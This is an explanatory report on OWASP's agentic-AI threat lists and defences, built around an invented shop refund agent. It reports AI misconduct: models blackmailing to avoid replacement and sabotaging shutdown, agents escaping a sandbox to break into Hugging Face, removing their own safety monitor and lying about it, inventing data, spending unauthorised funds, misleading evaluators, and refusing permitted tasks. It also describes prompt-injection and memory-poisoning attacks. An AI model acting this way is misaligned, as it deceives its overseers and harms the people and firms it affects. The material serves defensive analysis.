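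Snapshots take up storage, and restoring the agent's memory from one erases any correct entries made since. Restoring memory also can't undo some actions, such as a refund the shop has already paid to a fraudster. The shop could hold each refund for a day, which would leave time to cancel it but make honest customers wait.

### Halting rules

A halting rule stops an agent when it crosses a set limit. OWASP suggests suspending processes that use more than a set amount of resources, which would have cut short the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill. This simple rule works even when no one knows why the agent went wrong.

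It works less well against T5, because an agent with a false belief may behave normally. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite that shares its name with the Cloud Security Alliance's method, found that wrong runs often finish without any clear error signal. The shop would therefore do better to limit results, such as the total it refunds in an hour, than to wait for error messages. Even with such a limit, a false rule that adds three refunds a day could go unnoticed for months.

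A limit can also stop the agent at a bad time. If the shop sells a faulty kettle and hundreds of customers ask for their money back, refunds should rise suddenly, but the limit could halt the agent. A malicious customer could trigger the same halt by submitting many claims. To reduce the damage, the limit could stop only payments, so that the agent keeps recording requests while an employee investigates.

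## Does deceptive behaviour belong in a list of security threats?

An agent behaves deceptively when it misleads people about what it is doing or why. The refund agent would do this if it paid a customer twice and then sent the shop's staff a daily report listing only one payment. Deception is an odd item for a security list because most entries describe something an attacker does, and an agent can deceive people without any attacker involved. OWASP includes it anyway, but it defines the threat in two ways, and some of its examples are weaker than they look.

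### Two definitions of T7

T7 covers misaligned as well as deceptive behaviour. An agent is misaligned when it pursues something its developers or users did not want. In its taxonomy's summary table, OWASP says T7 arises when agents develop misaligned or deceptive strategies "without direct malicious input". But its longer description starts with attackers who exploit prompt injection, and only then mentions a model's own tendency to get round constraints to reach a goal.

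An engineer at the shop who read only the longer description might treat T7 as one more result of doctored invoices. One who read the table would also ask what the agent does under pressure, for instance if the shop tells it to close 95 per cent of complaints within a day and it can't do that honestly. OWASP's advice on defences focuses more on attackers. It groups T7 with goal manipulation and untraceability, and the group's stated aim is to stop attackers from manipulating an agent's intent.

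ASI10, rogue agents, has the same ambiguity. Palo Alto Networks defines rogue agents as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals. But *OWASP ASI10*, a page from another security vendor, PointGuard AI, gives the example of an agent that is supposed to cut costs and deletes the company's backups, which can happen without an attacker. It also includes bad behaviour that continues after the malicious text that started it is removed. That case falls between the two definitions, because an attacker caused the behaviour but no longer controls it.

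Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate the entry with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and give Replit as the example. According to OWASP, Replit's agent deleted the database and then produced false test results that hid the failure. This is the clearest case of an agent covering something up among the real incidents that OWASP cites.

OWASP's AIVSS has no entry for rogue agents among its ten core risks. It lists poor alignment as one cause of tool misuse, and under that risk it describes a "rogue trading agent" that misinterprets an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to stop. In effect, the AIVSS group treats going rogue as a condition that can emerge through other risks. This avoids counting the same loss twice, but an agent that gave staff a false report without misusing any tool would have no obvious place in the list.

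Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found a related gap in OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems. The guide covers deception by compromised or spoofed agents, but not misreporting by a legitimate agent that is trying to meet its own target. In their example, one agent exaggerates its success to the agent that checks its work, so that the checker won't undo the work.

The simplest repair would be to define T7 by what the agent does, and to record separately whether an attacker caused it.

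### Error, overreach and deception

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places failures on a spectrum. Ordinary errors are at one end. In the middle, a model exploits a loophole, conceals information or does harm because this helps it reach an objective. CSIS puts the worst current cases here. At the far end would be a model with a lasting goal incompatible with what people want.

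Suppose the shop discovers that a customer received $400 instead of $200. Several threats could explain the overpayment, and the records would look different for each.

| Explanation | What the records would show | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent misread the payment system's reply, and its report repeats the mistake | None, or T5 if the mistake spreads |
| Goal manipulation | Text from the customer told the agent to pay twice | T6 |
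| Too much trust in the agent | An employee approved the second payment because the agent's explanation sounded convincing | T15, ASI09 |
| Misalignment without deception | The agent paid twice to close the case sooner, and reported both payments | T7 |
| Deception | The agent's log contains two payments, and its report to staff lists one | T7 |

The third explanation is about the employee, who may be misled by an honest but mistaken report if they trust the agent too much, or may catch a deceptive report by checking it. OWASP's definition of T15 also requires an attacker who uses the agent to manipulate its user.

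Even the last row doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive, since a bad summary could have left out a line. An investigator can show that the log and the report conflict, but a motive is much harder to prove.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, separates misalignment from deception by plotting agent incidents on two scales, deceptiveness and overreach. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. An agent can score high on one scale without scoring high on the other.

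"Knowingly" is difficult to judge, as an incident from January 2026 shows. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target during a hacking exercise, which made the task impossible. According to SC World's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent*, the model tried to quit eight times and couldn't. It then found a stranger's computer on the internet, took it for part of the exercise and broke into it. The testers had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it said 79 per cent of the time that the machine was a target built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that the machine was real but still part of the exercise.

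This looks much more like a reckless error than deception, although the computer's owner still suffered a real break-in. Anthropic's explanation of its incidents has shifted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, repeats a critic's point that the company told Congress the cause was a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. SC World reports that Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Both explanations can be true, because a misconfiguration gave the agent access and the agent's behaviour turned that access into an attack.

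### The stories behind the entry

OWASP illustrates T7 with five scenarios. In the most dramatic, a simulated military drone treats its operator's order to abort as an obstacle, with lethal results. The story comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force gave in London in May 2023. After it spread, Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment that the Air Force had never run. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

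So the drone story is not evidence of how any system behaves. The reasoning behind it is sound, since an agent that scores points only for destroying targets gains nothing by obeying an order to stop. But OWASP's word "reportedly" may not be enough to keep readers from thinking the story really happened.

The CAPTCHA scenario happened in a test, which OpenAI described in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Testers from the Alignment Research Center had the model try to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The model came up with the lie itself, but the testers had set up the task and carried out steps for it,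 so OWASP's summary, in which an agent "hired a human", makes the model sound more independent than it was.

OWASP's insider-trading scenario resembles a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research in which GPT-4 acted as a trader in a simulated company. GPT-4 traded on a tip about a merger and then usually hid the reason from its manager. OWASP mentions the illegal trades but not the concealment, which is the part that belongs under deception.

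In the self-preservation scenario, an agent manipulates its system so that nobody can shut it down. This scenario now has some experimental support. In a 2025 study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. OWASP gives no source for the remaining scenario, in which a trading agent orders restricted materials because it puts profit before the rules.

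### Evidence from experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), the most often cited study on this question, put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the agent reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to have it replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

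These rates don't show how often an agent would blackmail someone at work, because the researchers deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Whether a model thinks it is being tested also seems to matter. In a variant of the test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Because a blackmailing agent tells its victim what it wants, the study is better evidence for the misaligned half of T7 than for the deceptive half.

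Researchers later tested for deception more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported behaviour consistent with scheming, or hidden misalignment, across leading models in controlled tests, according to a copy of the announcement kept by Longterm Wiki.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes similar behaviour in Claude Mythos 5. The Japanese news site ITmedia reports that the model sometimes misled users or evaluators about the quality of its work. When several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival. It also sometimes refused permitted tasks because it judged them harmful. Anthropic had set up extreme conditions to bring out such tendencies, but still raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

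### OpenAI's published cases

Since September 2026, OpenAI has followed a framework for publishing cases in which its models misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes several of the earlier ones, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) covers two later ones. The table sorts six of the cases roughly along METR's two scales.

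| What the agent did | Overreach | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | Yes | None reported |
| Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access | Yes | None reported |
| Used someone's exposed access key to look for earnings figures, failed, and invented them | Yes | Yes, it presented them as real data |
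| Added instructions to its own working notes to hide mistakes from the user | None reported | Yes |
| As an automated grader of other models, tried to file fraudulent reports | Unclear | Yes |
| Removed its own safety monitor during a coding job, then denied it | Yes | Yes |

Some of these were more than careless errors. In the wallet case, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the last case, OpenAI has not settled whether the agent was following its instructions too eagerly or has some tendency to avoid monitoring.

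The largest incident took place in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find the answers to their test. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend.

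Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort.

The agents also took on goals from one another. When one agent hesitated because breaking into a real company seemed to be outside its task, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This is very close to goal manipulation, but the manipulator was an agent run by OpenAI itself.

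### Unknown likelihood

According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. Estimating that would also require the number of runs in which it could have occurred. If 19 cases came from 19,000 comparable runs, a shop handling 10,000 complaints a year might expect ten cases a year. If they came from 19 million runs, the shop might expect one a century.

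Neither figure would apply directly to the shop. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the six cases OpenAI published in September all came from training or evaluation, and some involved unreleased models. The count is also incomplete, because OpenAI chooses what to publish and finds some cases late. Forlini reports that the four cases added in mid-October all dated from June, and that OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

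The best outside judgement comes from METR, which has had unusual access to AI companies, including for the pilot on rogue agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

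A low rating on those grounds might not hold for the next model. It also concerns the risk of catastrophe, so it is little help in predicting whether the refund agent will misreport a payment.

### The case for leaving it out

Security analysis usually starts with an attacker, and a shop can roughly judge what fraudsters want and can do. When an agent misreports its own work, there is no attacker to study. For accidents, NIST recommends estimating likelihood from historical evidence, but the published cases don't supply it. A shop that listed T7 would have to guess, and the drone story would probably raise the guess.

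The defences are also less proven than access limits. OWASP first suggests training models to refuse harmful tasks, which the shop can't do if it rents its model from a supplier. OWASP also suggests checking whether an agent's behaviour is consistent and using other models to verify its truthfulness. In the hospital-data case, the model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag what the agent had done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* guide warns developers that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

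Detection is even harder when deception is rare. Suppose one complaint in a thousand involves a deceptive report, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 complaints, it would catch nine deceptive reports and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Employees who review the flags may soon start dismissing them unread.

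Microsoft's split between security and safety failures offers T7 a tidier home, on the safety side.

### The case for keeping it

A cap on refunds limits the loss whether a fraudster tricked the refund agent or the agent issued improper refunds to meet a target. Security teams also already deal with insiders who misuse legitimate access. An agent that exceeds its authority using the shop's own credentials poses much the same problem, although it has no personal motive, such as a grudge or debts, that someone might notice.

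Whether an incident has an outside attacker can also differ between the organisations involved. No outsider attacked OpenAI's agents, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose security staff had to respond before anyone told them that the intrusion came from a test gone wrong. A company that classified such behaviour only as a safety matter might leave it to people who cannot cut off an agent's access.

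The strongest reason to list deceptive behaviour is that doing so leads to defences an analysis of attackers would probably miss, such as letting an agent give up. Both the Hugging Face agents and Claude Opus 4.6 did damage after they got stuck on tasks they couldn't solve or leave. The shop could let its agent mark a complaint as unresolved and hand it to an employee, without counting this against the agent's target.

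The other is to stop relying on the agent's own account of its work. T7 is a reason to start a fraud investigation with the payment system's records, which the agent can't edit, rather than with the agent's report, where an investigator might otherwise begin. A short program could compare the two every night and catch omissions without having to decide whether they were accidental or deliberate.

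On this evidence, T7 belongs on the list, provided nobody reads its inclusion as a claim about how often agents deceive. The nightly comparison covers only statements that the shop's records can contradict. If the agent wrongly told a customer that the return deadline had passed, no payment would follow and the two sets of records would still match.

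## How does a listed threat lead to a choice of defence?

The shop could choose its nightly comparison of payments and reports by thinking about one threat. Choosing defences for the whole list is harder because the shop can afford only a few. OWASP's taxonomy helps by providing six questions for identifying the threats that apply to a system and six "playbooks" for finding possible defences against them.

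### The refund agent's answers

| Question | The shop's answer | Threats that apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent work out its own steps? | Yes, it decides which orders to look up and when to pay | T6 goal manipulation, T7 deceptive behaviour, T8 untraceability |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | Yes, it keeps notes between sessions | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucination |
| 3. Does it act through tools? | Yes, it pays refunds, but it doesn't run code | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T17 supply chain compromise |
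| 4. Does it rely on authentication? | Yes, the payment system accepts the agent's key as proof of identity | T9 identity spoofing |
| 5. Does it need people in order to work? | Yes, customers, though no employee approves refunds yet | T15 human manipulation |
| 6. Does it depend on several agents? | Yes, a second agent checks for fraud | T12 communication poisoning, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

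Three threats do not apply because the agent runs no code (T11), nobody reviews its work yet (T10), and the shop wrote its own connections instead of using a protocol such as MCP (T16).

The other fourteen threats apply, so the questions narrow the list very little. They establish whether a threat is possible, and almost every threat is possible for an agent with memory, tools and a partner. OWASP evidently used more judgement in its own expense-claims example, which lists only nine threats. That agent acts through tools, so reading the third question literally would have added at least resource overload.

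Sotiropoulos's slides offer a quicker filter, matching eight kinds of deployment to the Top 10 entries that deserve most attention. For a group of agents inside one company, he picks ASI03, ASI06, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10. He leaves out goal hijack and tool misuse, an odd gap for an agent that reads strangers' invoices and pays out money, but he includes both for a single agent built in-house. The refund agent fits both kinds of deployment, and the two selections together contain every entry except supply chain vulnerabilities.

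The shop can narrow things further by writing one sentence on how each threat would happen in its own system. OWASP's scenarios can help. In one for T14, an attacker keeps escalating a request between two agents until the system assumes someone has already validated it. At the shop, the fraud checker might send a case back for more information, and the refund agent might mistake that for approval. In a scenario for T9, a thief finds a long-lived key in badly configured cloud storage, which could easily happen to a small company.

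The sentence for T13 is less convincing. OWASP describes a rogue agent impersonating an agent that approves payments, but an attacker would first have to get one into a system that has only two agents. The shop could reasonably leave this threat for later.

### What the playbooks offer

The playbooks contain about a hundred measures, counting repeats. OWASP sorts them into prevention, response and monitoring. The table gives a few that would suit the shop.

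| Playbook | Threats covered | Measures the shop could use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | T6, T7, T8 | Logs that nobody can alter, and a flag when the agent approves something it earlier refused |
| 2. Memory | T1, T5 | A recorded source for each entry, and a time limit on keeping it |
| 3. Tools and supply chains | T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 | Approval before financial actions, and access to a tool only while the agent needs it |
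| 4. Identity and privileges | T3, T9, T16 | Keys that expire quickly |
| 5. Human reviewers | T10, T15 | Automatic approval for low-risk cases, so that people see only the serious ones |
| 6. Several agents | T12, T13, T14 | Authenticated messages, and limits on which agents may communicate |

The shop should adapt these measures to its own case. OWASP recommends "explicit user approval" for financial actions, which protects a user whose assistant is about to spend their money. But the refund agent's user is the customer, who would approve their own refund, so the shop needs an employee to approve it instead.

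The playbooks also don't recommend a limit on the value of a payment. OWASP recommends rate limits, which restrict how often an agent uses a tool, so they would interrupt a thousand refunds of $1 but allow a single refund of $5,000. The closest advice is a general line under T2 about setting "clear operational boundaries". The shop has to turn that into a dollar limit, and doing so may be the most useful result of the exercise.

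Suppose the shop considers five defences:

- **Refund cap with human approval.** Refunds above $100 wait for an employee. Smaller ones go out automatically until they total $1,000 in a day, and then pause until an employee releases them.
- **Checked and sourced memory.** A program records where each entry came from and rejects general rules about refunds unless staff wrote them.
- **Narrow credentials.** The agent's key expires after an hour. It can refund only an existing order, up to the price paid and to the card that paid, and it can open only the current customer's records.
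- **Authenticated messages.** Each agent attaches a cryptographic code to its messages, so the other can detect forgeries and alterations.
- **Signed logs.** The payment tool, which the agent can't edit, records every action and signs the record so that later changes show.

### Threats against defences

The next table shows how each defence affects nine of the fourteen threats. It leaves out T13 for the reason above, T5 because its marks would match T1's, and T4, T15 and T17 because they need other measures, such as limits on computing costs and checks on outside software. The marks are illustrative judgements about an invented system, and another engineer could reasonably change several of them.

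| Threat at the shop | Refund cap | Checked memory | Narrow credentials | Authenticated messages | Signed logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: a customer plants a false refund rule | Limits | Less likely | – | – | Reveals |
| T2: the agent pays $2,000 on a $200 order | Limits | – | Blocks | – | Reveals |
| T3: a customer gets the agent to use a function meant for staff | Limits | – | Less likely | – | Reveals |
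| T6: an invoice makes the agent refund all past orders | Limits | – | Limits | – | Reveals |
| T7: the agent pays twice and reports one payment | Limits | – | Limits | – | Reveals |
| T8: nobody can reconstruct why a refund went out | – | – | – | – | Less likely |
| T9: a thief copies the agent's payment key | Limits | – | Limits | – | Reveals |
| T12: someone forges a "no fraud found" message | Limits | – | – | Blocks | Reveals |
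| T14: a case bounces between agents until it looks approved | Limits | – | – | – | Reveals |
| **Threats affected** | **8** | **1** | **5** | **1** | **9** |

If the shop ranks defences by how many threats each one covers, it should buy signed logs first, the refund cap second and narrow credentials third. But in eight of its nine rows, the log only shows the shop what went wrong, often after the money has gone.

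The shop could instead ask how each defence changes the worst outcome. A useful measure is the maximum completed effect, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* defines as the most serious thing an agent can finish doing before another independent decision is needed. Suppose the refund account holds $60,000. With signed logs alone, a fraudster who controls the agent could empty it. With the cap, the fraudster can get at most $1,000 before an employee has to release more.

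Careful fraudsters would stop just short of $1,000 each day, so that nobody ever has to make a decision. An employee could close that gap by reviewing the refunds every week, which would limit the shop's loss between reviews to $7,000.

If the shop fears a leak of customer data more than a loss of money, the order changes again. A refund cap does not stop the agent from sending out the records of 20,000 customers, but narrow credentials let it open only one customer's records at a time. A shop that can afford two defences and cares about both outcomes should therefore choose the cap and narrow credentials. Counting threats would have led it to choose the cap and signed logs.

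Checked memory does badly under both methods, yet it may still be worth building. Suppose a false rule causes three extra refunds a day at $60 each. The daily loss of $180 is well below the ceiling, but it adds up to $40,000 in about seven months. The weekly review might not catch it either, because each refund follows a rule that looks genuine. Methods based on the worst single event tend to miss slow losses like this one.

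The shop also has to decide where to enforce the cap. A hidden instruction in an invoice may override a cap written in the agent's instructions, and a thief with the payment key can bypass one enforced by the program around the agent. The cap therefore belongs in the payment system, and the marks in its column are for a cap enforced there.

### When a defence adds a threat

Once an employee approves refunds, the shop's answer to the fifth question changes and T10 applies. A typical order costs $200, so most full refunds will exceed the $100 threshold. If 5,000 refunds a year need approval, an employee will have a manageable 20 or so to review each working day. Raising the threshold to $250 would greatly reduce this work, but a refund based on a doctored invoice for a typical order would go through without review.

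OWASP also suggests giving reviewers short AI-written explanations so they can decide faster. At the shop, the invoice might have fooled the same agent that writes the explanation. The employee should see the invoice and the payment record before the explanation, even if that takes longer.

### Least agency and strong observability

The security vendor HUMAN Security points out that the Top 10 states two design principles before its ten risks. One is least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The other is strong observability, which means the owner can see what the agent did, why, and with which tools.

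Least agency goes further than the older principle of least privilege, which restricts what an account can reach. The shop applies least privilege when it gives the agent a key that can refund only existing orders. It also limits the agent's agency if an ordinary program, rather than a model, decides to refund any parcel that the courier reports lost. ThreatLocker, another security vendor, applies the term "least agency" to what an agent can invoke, under what conditions, and which actions need no oversight.

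The principle affects several threats at once because it can change the shop's answers to the six questions. If a fixed program replaces the fraud-checking agent, the sixth answer becomes "no", T12, T13 and T14 disappear, and the shop no longer needs authenticated messages between agents. If the remaining agent keeps nothing between sessions, most of T1 and T5 disappears too, although a customer could still mislead it within one conversation. Together, these changes would cut the shop's threats from fourteen to about nine before it built any defences. However, a fixed program catches only the kinds of fraud that someone wrote rules for.

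Observability also applies to every threat on the list, but for a different reason. After any incident, the shop needs a record of what the agent had read, which tool it used and who approved the action. It also needs records to judge its other defences, because without them it can't tell whether a quiet month means that the cap is working or that nobody has tried to get past it.

Some risk remains even if the shop gives the refund agent no more freedom than its job needs and records everything. The job is to pay refunds on evidence from customers, so a good forgery could still get a fraudster $100. WorkOS, which sells login and access software, therefore goes too far when it argues that every risk in the Top 10 comes from a failure of one or both principles.

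Recent cases support a more modest form of the advice. After reviewing six exploits and disclosures from the second quarter of 2026, OWASP advised defenders to constrain tools and credentials, track where inputs came from, and monitor what agents do. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells agent security, put containment first in comments that OWASP published in September, advising defenders to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

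### Tests organised by threat number

Numbered threats make it easier for testers to organise their work. OWASP's practice material includes deliberately vulnerable sample agents and FinBot, a platform for capture-the-flag contests, in which players learn by attacking a system.

At the shop, each test should check both the threat and its mark in the table. To test T1, an engineer plants a false rule in one session and asks for a refund under that rule in the next. For T12, the engineer sends a forged "no fraud found" message, which the refund agent should reject every time, because the table lists authentication as blocking forgeries. For T8, someone picks ten old refunds at random and tries to explain each from the logs alone. The test of the cap should assume that the attack has succeeded, so the engineer orders the agent to pay out as much as it can and sees where the payments stop.

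### Certificates and control catalogues

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. According to LatticeFlow AI, one of its controls requires qualified outsiders to test an agent's resistance to attack, in line with "a recognized adversarial threat taxonomy". Threat lists can therefore shape what a paid auditor looks for. The Cloud Security Alliance says the certifiers help a company fix its gaps, test the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, and then arrange an independent audit.

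OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps the standard's requirements to the ten ASI entries and back again. It identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, particularly agent identity, containment of running agents, monitoring, and proof of where components came from. The two defences that matter most to the shop are related to these areas, since narrow credentials are partly a matter of identity and the refund cap is a form of containment. A certificate might therefore have shown little about either defence when the mapping came out in May 2026, though AIUC-1's maintainers may have closed some of the gaps since then.

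Finance has a similar catalogue in the AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the industry. It links to six of the ten entries that Sotiropoulos and colleagues published. Tool misuse and identity abuse are among the four it doesn't link to, though it may still have controls for them under other names.

Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* links OWASP's lists to at least 17 other frameworks and offers a way to score a company's coverage. Such mappings can save a company from answering the same question for different auditors. However, a coverage score has the same weakness as the bottom row of the shop's table, because a defence that only reveals a threat may count as much as one that blocks it.

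### Vendors' mappings

Security vendors often map their products to the Top 10. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* claims that the company's products mitigate all ten risks. A buyer should ask what each product does about each risk.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* is more specific because it tags individual features of Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents, and Agent 365, its tool for managing them. The rule that an agent can't change its own logic unless someone republishes it is a good match for its tag, ASI10 (rogue agents). Other matches are loose. For example, Microsoft tags the ability to disable an agent with ASI07 (insecure communication between agents), but this only limits the damage from a forged message and doesn't help the receiving agent recognise the forgery. Microsoft tags no feature in the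 post with ASI06 (memory poisoning), although it refers readers to a separate mapping for all ten risks.

Sunglasses' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, from a small vendor of threat-detection software, is unusually frank about the limits of the vendor's product. It rates the product as covering six risks fully and one partly, and lists the other three (inter-agent communication, cascading failures and rogue agents) as gaps. These are more likely to matter to a customer with several agents, so the shop would learn more from this page than from a claim of complete coverage.

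### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard addresses the practical problem that each agent platform inserts safety checks in its own way. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, dates the standard's first public version to 27 May 2026. Its founders later donated it to OWASP, which announced the donation in September.

The standard specifies points, called hooks, at which a platform pauses the agent and consults a policy. According to the Agent Control Standard launch announcement, a hook fires when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to action, stores a memory, runs code or calls on another agent. The policy then allows, denies or modifies the action before it takes effect. The main benefit presented in OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is that a company can write a policy once and use it with different agent frameworks.

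Several of the shop's defences can run at these hooks. When the agent calls the refund tool, a policy can deny any payment above $100 and send the case to an employee. When the agent stores a memory, a policy can reject a general refund rule. When the agent contacts the fraud checker, another policy can examine the message. These policies can be ordinary programs that compare numbers and names.

Two other parts of the standard cover logging and inventory. The inventory is an agent bill of materials, which OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* describes as a changing record of the agent's tools, models, capabilities and dependencies. It would help with T17, because the shop could quickly check whether it uses a component that someone has tampered with.

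Hooks fire only when the agent acts, so they don't help against a thief who uses the agent's key to contact the payment system directly. The shop still needs narrow credentials and a cap at the payment system. When the standard launched, its work on agent identity and short-lived credentials was still under way.

The standard also leaves the choice of rules to its users, so a company could install every hook and still allow everything. Fogel, whose employer Pillar helped found the standard, describes the Top 10 as a catalogue of how agents fail. Roughly, a team can use the list to decide what to check for and put those checks in the standard's hooks.

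Buyers should watch the initials. Microsoft has its own Agent Control Specification, also called ACS, for governing agents while they run.

### Has a list changed what anyone built?

The best example comes from OWASP's own leaders. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, has put OWASP's proposal for an agent naming service into production. This is weak evidence that the threat lists lead to defences, because the naming service came from a separate OWASP proposal. The same post reports that NVIDIA cites OWASP's threat modelling guide heavily and that Amazon Web Services refers to the taxonomy or embeds it in products. References show influence on what people write, but that influence may not extend to what they build.

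Sunglasses comes closer to showing a direct effect, since it made its three gaps the scope of a planned release, but a plan from one small vendor is weak evidence. Microsoft's mapping mostly attaches ASI numbers to general platform features, such as isolation and access controls, that a company would probably want anyway. Some people, including Bargury, worked on both the Agent Control Standard and OWASP's lists, but the standard's founders could have seen the need for it without a list.

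No published study appears to have compared companies that adopted a threat list with similar companies that didn't. A study could also ask teams to record their planned defences before and after working through a list, then have an independent tester attack both designs. OWASP's Adoption Challenge, which invites organisations to put the Top 10 into practice and offers recognition and certification, might produce useful records if participants also reported what they changed.

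### When a list becomes a checklist

A common worry is that teams will tick off the numbered threats and stop thinking. In *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, makes the related argument that neither one-time validation nor periodic reviews are enough to ensure that agents are safe, because agents adapt and find ways around constraints.

That is true of the model's behaviour, which can vary from one run to the next, but less true of fixed limits. A cap in the payment system works the same way however the model reasons, so a test of it stays valid until someone changes the payment system. The same ISACA article recommends making sure that an agent cannot cause material harm even when it misbehaves, and an occasional review can check this kind of defence.

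OWASP intends its lists to begin an analysis. It calls the Top 10 "a clear starting point", and its taxonomy treats threat modelling as a continuing process that changes with the system. That answers the objection to the lists themselves, but OWASP can't control how people use them. Certificates and coverage scores reward a company for having an entry against every numbered threat, and a busy team may well stop there. For a shop with no security staff, even a ticked list is probably better than nothing, because it might prompt someone to ask about the payment key.

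The danger is greatest when the system changes but the same threats still apply. Suppose the shop lets its agent issue discount codes as well as refunds. The answers to the six questions stay the same, so the list of threats does too, and every box is still ticked. But the refund cap doesn't cover discount codes, so a fraudster could ask for those instead. The shop will notice this gap only if it returns to "What are we working on?" and adds the new tool to its diagram.

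## How do scoring systems turn a threat into a number?

Unlike a checklist, a scoring system ranks threats by giving each one a number. The main system for agents, OWASP's AIVSS, starts with a flaw's severity score from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for ordinary software since 2005. It then raises that score according to what the agent containing the flaw can do.

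### What CVSS measures

CVSS rates the severity of a software or hardware flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident teams, published the current edition, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. An analyst rates eleven properties of the flaw, called Base metrics. Five describe how hard the flaw is to exploit, and six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in any other systems affected.

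The table rates one threat at the shop, in which a customer plants a false refund rule in the agent's memory.

| Base metric | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The customer writes to the agent over the internet |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The memory has no built-in protection to get round |
| Attack requirements (AT) | None | The attack works under normal conditions |
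| Privileges required (PR) | Low | An ordinary customer account is enough |
| User interaction (UI) | None | Nobody but the attacker has to do anything |
| Integrity of the agent's system (VI) | Low | The attacker alters some entries but has limited control over what follows |
| Confidentiality and availability of the agent's system (VC, VA) | None | No data leaks, and the agent keeps working |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems (SC, SI, SA) | None | The payment system works as designed |

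The result is 5.3. Analysts publish the score with its ratings, which they write as a short code (here beginning `AV:N/AC:L`), so that anyone can check the score.

The number is closer to a rank than a measurement. CVSS allows about 15 million combinations of ratings. FIRST sorted them into 270 sets of similar severity, had experts compare the sets, and fitted the resulting order to the scale. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

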